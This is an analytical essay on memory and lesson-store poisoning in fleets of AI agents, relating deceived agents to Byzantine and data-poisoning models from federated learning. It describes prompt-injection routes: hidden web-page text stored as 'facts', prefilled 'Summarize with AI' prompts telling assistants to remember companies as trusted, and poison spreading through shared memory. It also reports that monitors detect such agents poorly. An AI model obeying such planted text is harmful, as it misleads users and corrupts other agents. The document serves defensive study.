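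MIMPA's success rates probably overstate how often a deceived agent's notes would have the same effect. The attacker knew the exact question in advance and wrote its note to fit. Its choice of earlier questions also helped, because in 96% of cases at least one was among the three that the memory would rank closest to the target, compared with an expected 71% for a random choice. It then copied the note word for word, and the basic memory stored at least one copy in nearly every case. A deceived agent writes about the task it has just done, in its own words, and Dash and colleagues found that it often does not save the false claim.

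The person who edits the web page can still choose the subject and much of the wording. They don't need to predict an exact question, because any agent that connects to the payment service will face the same problem.

A deceived agent may also be harder to catch. Ahn and Chang had a language model read the discussions afterwards and look for agents that seemed to work against the team. With the basic memory, it flagged at least one of the three planting discussions in 33.7% of the TruthfulQA cases but only 3.0% of the medical ones. An auditor that looks for sabotage may find even less when an agent is deceived, because that agent is trying to help the team.

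### Lessons that travel without messages

In MIMPA, the agents also talk to each other, but Xiong and colleagues point out that poison can spread even between agents that never exchange a message. One agent writes an entry in its private memory, the system moves it to shared memory, and another agent retrieves it later. A defence that monitors only messages between agents would miss this.

Their main experiments use eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, on 200 tasks over three rounds. The researchers adapted five published attacks and paired each with a different benchmark. Their damage rate is the share of honest agents' final answers where the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry and then failed the task. Without a defence, the average rate ranged from 21% to 51% with Qwen3.5-122B and from 29% to 84% with Gemma 4 31B. The poison may not have caused every failure, since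 in separate tests without an attack, teams running on Gemma succeeded on only 34% of tasks in the benchmark for long user histories.

MAPLE-Guard, the defence that Xiong and colleagues propose, checks an entry when an agent writes it, when the system moves it to shared memory, when an agent retrieves it, and when it is about to pass to a different agent. Fixed rules score the entry's wording and origin, with nearly half of the weight on where it came from and how it has travelled. On the long-history benchmark, removing the check before sharing raised the damage rate the most, from 0.9% to 14.5%, presumably because sharing an entry exposes many more agents to it. In a separate test on choosing actions in apps, the rate was 0.1% with all four checks and 21.6% with the same scoring applied only at retrieval.

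Much of this protection depends on knowing which answers are right. After each task, the guard raises its trust in the entries used if the task succeeded and lowers it if the task failed, and the benchmark's answer key determines which happened. Without this feedback, the damage rate in the app test rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. A working fleet often has no answer key. If the guard counted a successful connection as success, each use of the certificate rule would raise its trust in the rule. The guard also failed to stop some attacks in the main experiments. With Gemma, one attack through tools still had a damage rate of 56.1%.

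Lessons can even spread outside the fleet. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) considers personal assistants with different owners, private memories and no direct contact. A poisoned file puts the attacker's content in one assistant's memory. That assistant later reproduces the content in a document, and another assistant that reads the document stores the content too. Restricting access to the lesson store would not block this route.

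### Contamination without an attacker

A shared lesson can cause errors even when nobody has poisoned anything. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users and carry what they learn from one to the next. In their example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores this definition. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition and gives the wrong count.

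The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and tested them on two agents. One queries two hospital databases and reuses stored examples of earlier queries. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace and sees the full history of conversations with all users. The conventions changed the results of later users' tasks in 60% and 71% of runs on the two databases and in 57% on Slack.

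These rates do not estimate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors if the agent reused them, and paired them with related tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. They also used an older model, GPT-4o. But the experiment shows that an honest writer with accurate information can still store a lesson that misleads the next reader, because the lesson is true only in its original setting.

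Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove user-specific conventions before anything entered the shared memory. On Slack, where the memory consisted of conversation, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases it fell only to 41% and 33%, because the stored examples included program code, which could still treat "last year" as the past twelve months after the model deleted the sentence defining it.

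Many of these errors would be hard for a user to notice. On one of the hospital databases, before any cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

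## Can a deceived agent be counted as a Byzantine participant?

A Byzantine participant may send anything, including whatever a deceived agent would send. So if a combining rule tolerates any behaviour from *f* participants, it also tolerates *f* honest agents that believed a bad web page, because the guarantee doesn't depend on their intentions.

Counting deceived agents among the *f* also changes the target. The rule is now meant to approximate the average of only the honest agents that the page did not mislead. Suppose ten agents vote on whether to leave certificate checks on. Two have read the attacker's page, another is malicious, and six of the remaining seven correctly vote to leave the checks on. That answer gets at least six of the ten votes, whatever the deceived and malicious agents do.

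The number of agents counted as Byzantine can differ from one claim to the next. An agent that is wrong about the payment service may have excellent notes on the company's database, and discarding those notes would be wasteful. Since the definition of robust aggregation concerns a single round, a fleet can apply it to each claim separately. Then *f* only has to cover the malicious agents and those that are wrong about that claim.

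The deceived agent fits federated learning's data poisoning threat model, in which a participant follows the prescribed algorithm correctly but on corrupted data. If an agent has read a hundred pages and an attacker edited one of them, only part of its data is poisoned. But the edited page may be its only source on how to connect to the payment service, in which case all of its data on that question is poisoned.

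Data poisoning is a special case of Byzantine failure, so a defence against Byzantine failure also works against poisoning. It might still be the wrong defence if poisoning, as the weaker threat, allowed a better guarantee. Theorists have reached different answers about whether it does, depending on how they measure the damage and how far the poisoned data can push an update.

### Poisoned data can replace false updates

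Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning, in which every user gets a model of their own. User *n* has a dataset $\mathcal{D}_n$ and a personal model $\theta_n$, and a shared model $\rho$ connects the users. The system looks for the models that minimise

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n,\mathcal{D}_n)+\sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n).$$

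The loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly a user's model fits that user's data. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ grows as the user's model moves away from the shared one. A very heavy penalty makes all the models practically the same, which amounts to ordinary federated learning.

Suppose one user wants to move the shared model to a target of their choice. They can send false updates (a gradient attack), adapting them to what they observe in each round, or they can make up a dataset before training starts and then follow the protocol. By the theorem, a gradient attack that converges can bring the shared model to a given target if and only if, for every ε > 0, some dataset can bring it within ε of that target.

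The proof turns an attack with false updates into one with poisoned data in two steps. First, if the false updates settle down, they end in a constant push on the shared model, and the attacker can find a fixed personal model that would produce nearly the same push if reported in every round. Second, the attacker labels many examples with the answers this personal model would give. The system learns well from users' data, so it learns the attacker's model as it would anyone else's.

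The theorem needs several conditions:

- The losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and the size of the training steps is constant.
- The penalty is one of a few standard types.
- A user who supplies enough honest data ends up with approximately the model that generated those data, whatever the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.
- There is one attacker, and the other users' datasets stay the same.

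Linear and logistic regression meet the learning condition. Deep neural networks generally don't, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. For these networks, the theory essentially covers only the last layer, with the earlier layers already trained and fixed.

The attack can require relatively little made-up data. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the shared model to classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. About 2,000 made-up images were enough to overcome 60,000 honestly labelled ones. For linear regression, a single made-up example is enough in theory, but its size must grow with the number of users, so even a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many examples of ordinary size, but the number needed grows as the square of the number of users.

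Farhadkhani and colleagues also note that data poisoning is harder to detect than a gradient attack, because the attacker can hand over the entire dataset, prove that every calculation was correct and insist that the data are genuine. A deceived agent could sincerely do the same by citing the page it read.

So in the worst case, following the protocol doesn't help if somebody else chooses the participant's data. This doesn't establish how often a deceived agent comes near that worst case. The theorem assumes that the attacker can design the whole dataset to fit what the other users supply, whereas someone who edits a web page controls one of many things that an agent reads and may know nothing about the other agents.

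The equivalence also concerns a server that simply adds up the updates. In a later paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that such comparisons do not cover methods with any built-in robustness. But the 2022 paper derives two limits that apply to every learning algorithm. No algorithm can withstand poisoned data from half or more of the users. With *F* bad users out of *N*, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average is less than *F*/(*N* − *F*) times the largest disagreement between two honest users. *F*/(*N* − *F*) is a quarter with two bad users out of ten, and two thirds with four.

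### An error that no defence can remove

The later paper, from 2024, asks directly whether a defence against Byzantine failure is overkill when the real threat is poisoned data. Let $Q^{(\mathcal{H})}(\theta)$ be the average loss of the honest workers with model θ, and $Q^*$ the lowest value it can take. If training ends with the model $\hat\theta$, the error is $Q^{(\mathcal{H})}(\hat\theta)-Q^*$. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that when *f* of *n* workers have fully poisoned data, no method of the usual iterative kind can guarantee an error below the order of

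$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Here ζ² is the limit on heterogeneity. A worker's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, with a length that gives the rate of the rise. For any model, the squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average must be at most ζ², averaged over the workers. The other constant, μ, describes how steep the loss is away from its minimum:

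$$\lVert\nabla Q^{(\mathcal{H})}(\theta)\rVert^2\;\ge\;2\mu\,\bigl(Q^{(\mathcal{H})}(\theta)-Q^*\bigr).$$

If μ is large, the loss is always steep where the model is poor, so the gradient gives training a clear direction. The theorem also assumes that a constant *L* limits how fast gradients change as the model changes, and that the noise from sampling individual data points is limited.

An example with ten workers, two of them poisoned, and ζ = μ = 1 illustrates the idea of the proof. Each worker holds one number *x* and has loss (θ − *x*)²/4. Eight workers hold 0 and two hold 4. If the two with 4 are poisoned, the best θ for the honest workers is 0. If instead two of the workers with 0 are poisoned, the honest workers hold six 0s and two 4s, and the best θ for them is 1.

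The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Choosing 0 or 1 risks an error of 1/4. The safest choice is 0.5, which gives an error of 1/16 in either case. All ten workers follow the protocol throughout, so this error does not depend on anybody sending a false update.

On the other side, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a known Byzantine defence achieves an error of the same order even if the *f* workers can send anything. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these with the trimmed mean. The result holds if *L*/μ is below some constant and *n* is at least (2 + ν)*f* for some fixed ν > 0, which keeps the bad workers clearly below half. Under these conditions, the number of training rounds is also of the same order for both threats. The part due to noise grows in proportion to 1 + *f*, so two bad workers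 roughly triple that part.

By this measure, the Byzantine defence is not excessive, but bounds of "the same order" can still differ by a large factor. In the example, no method can guarantee an error below 1/16, while the general upper bound for the trimmed mean after long training is 12. The trimmed mean does far better than that here because it drops both fours and two of the zeros and settles on 0, so its error is at most 1/4.

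A more serious limitation for agents is that the error is averaged over all the honest workers' data. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave out targeted attacks, which make a model fail on particular inputs. The certificate rule does this kind of harm because it affects only tasks that involve one payment service. Its effect could be tiny when averaged over everything the fleet does, so a guarantee about the average would still hold with the rule in the store. Applying the guarantee to each claim separately avoids this problem, but only if enough agents know something about each claim.

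### When plain averaging does better

Fully poisoned data can, in principle, push an update as far as the attacker likes, but much real corruption is milder. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers workers whose examples are genuine but carry wrong labels, such as spam marked as legitimate email. Any share of a worker's labels may be wrong, but the worker follows the protocol. In this setting, the plain mean sometimes has a better guarantee than the rules designed to replace it, even though one Byzantine worker can ruin it.

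Their analysis uses two distances. The first, *A*, is the greatest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. The second, ξ, is the greatest distance between an honest worker's gradient and that same average, so it is another measure of heterogeneity. If a share δ of the workers is poisoned, averaging all the gradients leaves a lasting error of order δ²*A*² at most. No method that treats all workers alike can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of *A*² and ξ².

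For softmax regression, a standard classifier, Peng and colleagues prove that *A* is bounded, because changing a label can change the gradient only by a limited amount. They also show that *A* is at most of the same order as ξ when the honest data differ greatly, for instance when each worker has examples of only one class. In that case the mean is order-optimal, meaning no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

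The table gives the factor that multiplies ξ² in this very heterogeneous case. Centred clipping shortens updates that are far from a reference point. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average.

| Rule | Factor | One tenth poisoned | Two tenths poisoned | Four tenths poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ² | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.11 | 4 |
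| Centred clipping | δ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 0.25 | no guarantee |

With a poisoned share of 0.4, δ² is 0.16. For the trimmed mean, this is divided by (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, which gives 4, or 25 times as much. The divisor is small because the trimmed mean keeps few values. With four poisoned workers out of ten, it drops the four highest and the four lowest values and averages the remaining two. These factors give the order of magnitude of the guarantees, without their constants, so they don't predict actual errors. The full bound for the trimmed mean is even looser because it also grows with the number of honest workers or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller.

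An example with single numbers shows why. If four honest workers send 0, four send 2, and two poisoned workers also send 2, the honest average is 1.0 and the plain mean of all ten values is 1.2. The trimmed mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest values, is 1.33 because it removes two honest zeros and leaves the twos with a larger majority. The result reverses when the honest workers largely agree. If they send values between 0.8 and 1.2 that again average 1.0, the two poisoned twos still move the plain mean to 1.2, but the trimmed mean removes both and is much closer to 1.0.

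Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that trained image classifiers with ten workers, one of which mislabelled its images. In one version, it changed each digit *b* to 9 − *b*. When each class of images belonged to a single worker, the mean gave the highest accuracy of the five rules compared, although every rule did worse than training without an attack. When the images were spread at random, so that the honest workers had similar data, the robust rules did better, and the mean was clearly the least accurate for softmax regression. For neural networks on similar data, most of the rules, including the mean, came close to the accuracy without an attack.

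A fleet of specialists is in a similar position to workers with one class of data each. If only one agent has ever worked with a certain supplier's system, a rule that drops anything reported by only a few agents will drop that agent's true lessons along with its false ones. In such a fleet, it may well be better to keep more lessons and accept some contamination than to treat every outlier as a possible Byzantine participant.

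Whether the fleet can rely on the result depends on *A*. If lessons are votes, *A* has an obvious limit, because an agent gets one vote however badly a page has misled it. A malicious agent also gets only one vote, so the distinction between deceived and malicious agents matters less for votes than for vectors. But most of the lesson stores described so far don't hold votes. An agent retrieves a few records and acts on them, and nothing averages a poisoned record with the fleet's other experience first.

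*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the condition is essential, because the limit on *A* fails under general data poisoning, where an attacker can change the examples as well as the labels. An attacker who writes a whole web page has at least that much freedom.

The 2026 paper extends the earlier result to networks without a server, in which each agent combines its own model with those of its neighbours. For robust rules, the error depends on the largest share of poisoned models that any honest agent combines, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends only on the share in the whole network. The first share can be much larger than the second. If one of ten agents is poisoned, the share in the whole network is 10%, but an honest agent that combines its own model with those of two neighbours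 may face a share of one third.

Peng and colleagues compared two layouts of a ten-agent network in which one agent was poisoned and each agent had data for a single digit. The weighted mean stayed accurate in both layouts, while five robust rules became much less accurate in one and did worse than the mean there. Agents that adopt lessons directly from one another form such a network, so the number of deceived agents in the fleet can look harmless even when one agent learns mostly from them.

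### Byzantine participants can react

The 2024 lower bound concerns how well training finds the best model for the honest workers' data. Boudou and colleagues studied how well the resulting model does on new data and found a difference between the two threats.

Their measure is uniform stability, which limits how much an algorithm can depend on any single training example. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one example in the honest workers' data and retraining never changes the expected loss on any test case by more than ε. The gap between its average performance on training data and on new data is then also at most ε.

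The main results are for convex losses whose gradients have a length of at most *C*. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which averages the *n* − *f* updates that agree best with one another, as measured by the variance in the direction in which they differ most. Under data poisoning, the misbehaving workers worsen stability by an amount of order

$$\frac{f}{n-f}.$$

Under Byzantine failure, if *f* is at least *n*/3, they can worsen it by at least the order of

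$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}.$$

Both expressions have the same multiplier, which grows with the number of rounds. Without that multiplier, the first is 0.67 and the second 1.41 when four workers out of ten are bad. When 49 out of a hundred are bad, they are 0.96 and 4.95. If fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, it is not known whether the two threats differ in order or only by a constant factor. In simulations with 15 workers, a Byzantine attack caused a larger error than the worst data poisoning for every number of bad workers from 1 to 7.

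The attack in the proof for the Byzantine case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are six honest workers and four Byzantine ones. Three of the honest workers send *C* and three send −*C*, so their average is zero. The Byzantine workers all send about 2.06*C*. The rule averages the six updates that agree best, which are now the four Byzantine ones and two of the honest *C*s. The model therefore moves by about 1.7*C* per round (times the step size) when it should stay where it is.

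The Byzantine workers also watch the honest updates. If somebody replaces one example in an honest worker's data, that worker's update changes slightly, and the Byzantine workers respond by sending enormous values. The rule discards these values and averages the honest updates, which hardly moves the model. Changing a single example therefore determines whether the model drifts far away or stays near its starting point.

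Poisoned workers cannot do this, for two reasons. They compute their updates from the same loss function as everyone else, so no choice of data can produce an update longer than *C*. The attacker also has to fix the poisoned data before training begins, and so cannot respond to what the honest workers send. These restrictions do not help with the kind of error that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, which depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction in each round. In the worst case, poisoned data spoil that estimate as badly as false updates do.

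### Pages that change between visits

The better of Boudou and colleagues' two guarantees, the one for poisoned workers, assumes fixed data. That assumption is doubtful for deceived agents that read the live web. An attacker can edit a page between visits or show different text to different visitors. If some of the fleet's work is public, such as published code, the attacker can also see which lessons have spread among the agents and adjust the page accordingly. The attacker can therefore adapt and coordinate what the deceived agents relay, even though the agents do neither themselves.

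The Byzantine guarantee still holds if the attacker changes the poisoned data in response to the training run, since it covers participants that react to everything they see. The better guarantee for data poisoning no longer follows, but it might weaken only modestly if the attacker can change nothing except data. Boudou and colleagues' proof compares two training runs in which the poisoned workers have the same data. If those data change in response to the run, but no update can be longer than *C*, the same reasoning should still give a limit of order *f*/(*n* − *f*), with the part caused by the bad workers about twice as large. Limiting each worker's influence therefore seems to matter more than keeping the data fixed.

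That limit is the harder premise to defend for written lessons. Every gradient has a length, and for some loss functions that length has a provable upper bound. No comparable measure exists for how much a sentence can change what its readers do. For example, a rule about certificates could be irrelevant to most tasks and disastrous for a few.

A deceived agent limits the attacker to some extent because it chooses what to write down, whereas a Byzantine participant can report the attacker's claim every time. A defender could reasonably use the write rates that Dash and colleagues measured to estimate the danger, but these rates don't give a worst-case guarantee, because they vary widely between systems and the attacker can keep rewording the page until more agents accept it. While an agent is hijacked, it may no longer choose what it writes, so it is safer to treat it as fully Byzantine.

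The Byzantine model is therefore a safe description of a single deceived agent. It can be too pessimistic, as the results on label poisoning and stability show, but it does not understate what the agent might contribute. A fleet that combines its lessons by voting can add one to *f* for each agent misled by a page, and the guarantee holds as long as *f* is less than half the number of agents voting on the claim.

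The theorems take *f* as given, however, and do not help estimate it. In federated learning, an attacker who wants to raise *f* by one usually has to take over another client or register a fake one. With a poisoned page, the increase depends on how many agents read and believe it.

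## What if one poisoned source reaches many honest agents?

A page that misleads many agents in the same way can push the number of bad participants above the Byzantine model's limit, *f*. It does not break the model's assumptions about behaviour, which already let bad participants coordinate. In federated learning, the usual reason to expect a small *f* is that an attacker needs more resources to control more clients. But a web page takes the same work to write whether one agent reads it or a hundred do.

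### What a bad client costs

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked what an attacker would need to poison a federated system in commercial use. Leading papers on attacks had assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and papers on defences up to 50%. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Buying that many cheap phones at roughly $25 each would cost more than $6 billion.

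The attacker would also have to break into each phone's operating system to send arbitrary updates, and get past antimalware software and Android's checks for abuse. Engineers would then have to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. The attacker could instead rent a network of hijacked phones or compromise a popular app. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that somebody with this much access could use it for other things, such as stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

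They conclude that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.01% of the clients, or poisons the data of at most 0.1%. The limit for poisoned data is higher because the attacker doesn't have to break into the phones. Both figures are judgements based on surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of compromised phones.

At these levels, plain averaging held up fairly well in their tests. On a benchmark of handwritten characters, poisoned data from 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while full control of only 0.01% of clients reduced it to 73.4%. With simple robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of the clients were bad.

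This analysis excludes fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps them out, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning.

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, assume a stronger attacker. They trained one model to recognise spam text messages and another to recognise malicious Android apps. They considered it realistic for up to 5% of clients to have poisoned data, or for up to 1% to be under the attacker's full control, and also tested higher shares of poisoned data. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the server uses plain averaging across many devices and the poisoned clients have all their labels reversed.

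| Clients with poisoned data | Spam detection | Malware detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 3.25 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 8.01 |

Up to 5%, the attack is barely noticeable. At 40%, the spam detector gets almost every message wrong. Robust rules delay this collapse but don't prevent it. With the trimmed mean, the spam detector lost 5.10 points at 30% and 44.58 at 40%. With Multi-Krum, which averages only updates close to many others, it lost 2.39 and 22.31. So the reassuring result depends much more on the 5% limit than on the choice of rule.

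Bi and colleagues also assume that clients with poisoned data do not collude effectively, because the attacker has little or no access to them. That is plausible if the attacker has to corrupt the data on each phone separately. But if all the clients in a fleet read the same page, the attacker can give them the same false data without access to any of them.

### One page and a hundred readers

An attacker can design a page to attract many agents. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint. The attacker writes a page on emergency travel bookings that is meant to rank highly in search results. A travel assistant's browser tool downloads the page and extracts all its text, including a passage hidden from human visitors. The assistant stores the passage as a useful fact and later recommends the attacker's fake travel provider. The article gives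 no success rate and covers only one assistant. In a fleet, however, every agent that runs a similar search may find the same page, and copies of one model working on similar tasks probably word their searches similarly.

Suppose a fleet has 100 agents and each has a 10% chance of learning a false rule. On average, ten agents will be wrong. If each agent learns from a different page and the pages are independent, the chance that 50 or more are wrong is

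$$\sum_{k=50}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{100-k}\approx 6\times10^{-24}.$$

If 100 agents each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 50 or more will practically never be wrong at once. But if they all copy the rule from one page that has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the chance that 50 or more are wrong is 10%, because a poisoned page makes all 100 wrong. The average number of wrong agents is ten in both cases.

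Most fleets would be somewhere in between. The table keeps the 10% chance for every page and divides the 100 agents equally among the pages.

| Different pages | Readers per page | Chance that 50 or more agents are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6 in 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 5 | 7 in a million |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 600 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 10 |

For the purposes of a majority vote, a hundred agents with ten pages between them are worth only ten independent voters.

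The shared page also makes it impossible to choose a safe *f*. With independent pages, if a defender set *f* to 20, more than 20 agents would be wrong only about once in 1,200 claims. Raising *f* a little would make such failures much rarer. With a single page, the chance that more than *f* agents are wrong is 10% for every *f* from 0 to 99. Raising *f* here weakens the guarantee, as shown earlier with the factor κ, without making failure less likely.

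These figures assume poisoning is accidental and equally likely to affect any page. A real attacker would choose the page with the most readers if they could, but popular pages may be better protected. If the payment company's official documentation has only a one in a thousand chance of being poisoned, a fleet that relies on it entirely will go wrong less often than one that takes a majority over ten pages with a 10% chance each. So it isn't always a mistake for all agents to use the same source, but the fleet's safety then depends on that source, however many agents there are.

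### How many readers write the lesson down?

Not every agent that reads a poisoned page stores its content. Suppose 80 of the 100 agents read the page about certificate checks. At the average write rates that Dash and colleagues measured in MPBench, about 27 of them would store the false rule if they ran on OpenClaw, which is well below half the fleet. If they ran on HERMES, about 53 would store it, which is just over half.

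This is only an illustration, because both rates are averages and the result depends on the wording of the page. If one wording convinces nearly every copy of the model and another convinces hardly any, an average write rate of 34% could mean that the attacker usually gets very few lessons and sometimes almost 80.

The 27 false lessons may be enough to win a vote if only stored lessons are counted. A lesson store normally contains only what agents chose to write. If the 20 agents that never saw the page all recorded the correct rule, and the 53 readers that didn't store the false one recorded nothing, the store would hold 27 false lessons and 20 true ones. The false rule would have a 57% majority, although 73 of the 100 agents had never adopted it. If all 100 agents voted instead and those 73 answered correctly, the false rule would lose easily.

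Robust aggregation makes the problem worse because it relies on honest participants resembling one another. The 27 agents read the same poisoned text, so their false lessons will look alike, while the correct lessons may come from different tasks and be worded differently. A rule that favours the largest group of similar contributions would therefore favour the false lessons.

### Majorities on small topics

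The certificate rule counts votes only from agents that write about the payment service. If only five agents do, three false lessons outvote the other two. Those three agents are 3% of the fleet, so a defender who looks at the whole fleet would see an honest majority of 97%.

Small groups of voters are risky even when no two agents read the same page. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three are wrong is

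$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086,$$

or roughly one in 120. In a fleet with 200 topics of this kind, one or two would be expected to have a false majority. If the five agents all learned from one page, the chance for each topic goes back up to 10%, and about 20 of the 200 topics would have one.

An attacker can exploit this by targeting topics that few agents know about. Misleading half of a large fleet about a popular programming language would be hard, because many agents use it and many pages describe it. But an obscure supplier's login procedure might have only five contributors and two relevant pages.

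A limit such as "at most 5% of the fleet will be wrong" is not useful for a topic with five voters, because even one wrong agent is 20% of them.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A fleet could try to avoid shared failures by running its agents on models from different companies. This works only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard set covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the set from Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They excluded the other questions because two good models would appear similar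 simply by both being right most of the time.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

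More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Replacing weak models in a fleet with strong ones may therefore reduce mistakes but make the models more likely to share them. Some of this agreement could come from the questions themselves, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a false statement on a web page can be tempting too, and its author can make it so deliberately.

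A check in which one model judges another's work is also weaker when the two make similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it systematically overestimated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A fleet that has a language model review new lessons could have this problem if the reviewer accepts the same false claims as the agents that write the lessons.

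*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some models may have known outcomes from their training data, but the correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions that appeared free of this problem.

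A standard formula shows how little a group gains from such similar members. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent forecasts. With *r* = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more doesn't help much, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.3. With *r* = 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters and a large crowd is worth almost five.

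Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event makes nearly everybody wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The comparison with people also comes from other research, and neither paper tested whether different models believe the same poisoned page. OpenClaw and HERMES stored plausible false facts at very different rates while running the same model, so a fleet might get more independence from mixing agent designs, with different rules for what to save, than from mixing models. Still, the results on errors make it unsafe to assume that a page that misleads one model will not mislead the others.

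### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have already tried to write to assistants' memories, so the attackers in these examples need not be criminals. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants found in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to plant a recommendation. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products.

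Most of these attempts used a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to cite it in future conversations. Some messages contained entire advertisements.

Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a ready-made software package whose makers advertised it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to rank higher in search results). Website plugins were also available. A company only has to install a plugin once, however many visitors click the button.

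These were attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded. It found that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. Unlike the certificate page, this method needs a user to click first, and the order to remember something then arrives as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that obeys is hijacked rather than deceived. Nothing suggests that these companies were targeting fleets with a shared lesson store.

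But the report is evidence about costs and motives. The federated-learning argument for a small *f* was that poisoning many clients is expensive and the attacker has better ways to make money. In the cases the report describes, poisoning many assistants was cheap, and the companies expected to profit from it directly.

Planted recommendations could also create the shared sources that make a fleet fragile. If many assistants store the same website as an authority, they may all consult it later. Microsoft points out that many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what visitors write there. An outsider could then reach every assistant that trusts the site by posting a false comment, without planting anything in their memories.

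### Listing who can fail together

The number *f* is a limit on how many participants may fail, but it doesn't show which ones are likely to fail together. Researchers in distributed computing can represent this by replacing *f* with a list of groups and assuming that one group on the list contains every participant that fails.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, call this list a fail-prone system. They studied data copied across several servers, and had experience building services meant to survive break-ins. They argued that simply assuming a limit on the number of compromised servers had an obvious weakness, because break-ins may not be independent. An attacker who gets into one server may easily get into others in the same building, under the same administrator or with the same software.

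Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, call the same kind of list an adversary structure. In multiparty computation, several parties calculate a joint result from private data without showing the data to one another.

If *P* is the full set of participants and $B_1,\dots,B_k$ are the groups on the list, the condition that corresponds to an honest majority is

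$$B_i\cup B_j\neq P\qquad\text{for all } i,j.$$

This means that no two groups on the list may together include everyone. The usual limit is a special case in which the list contains every group of *f* participants. Two such groups can cover everyone exactly when 2*f* is at least *n*, so the condition becomes *f* < *n*/2. Hirt (2016) also presents the two conditions side by side in *Compact Adversary Structures*.

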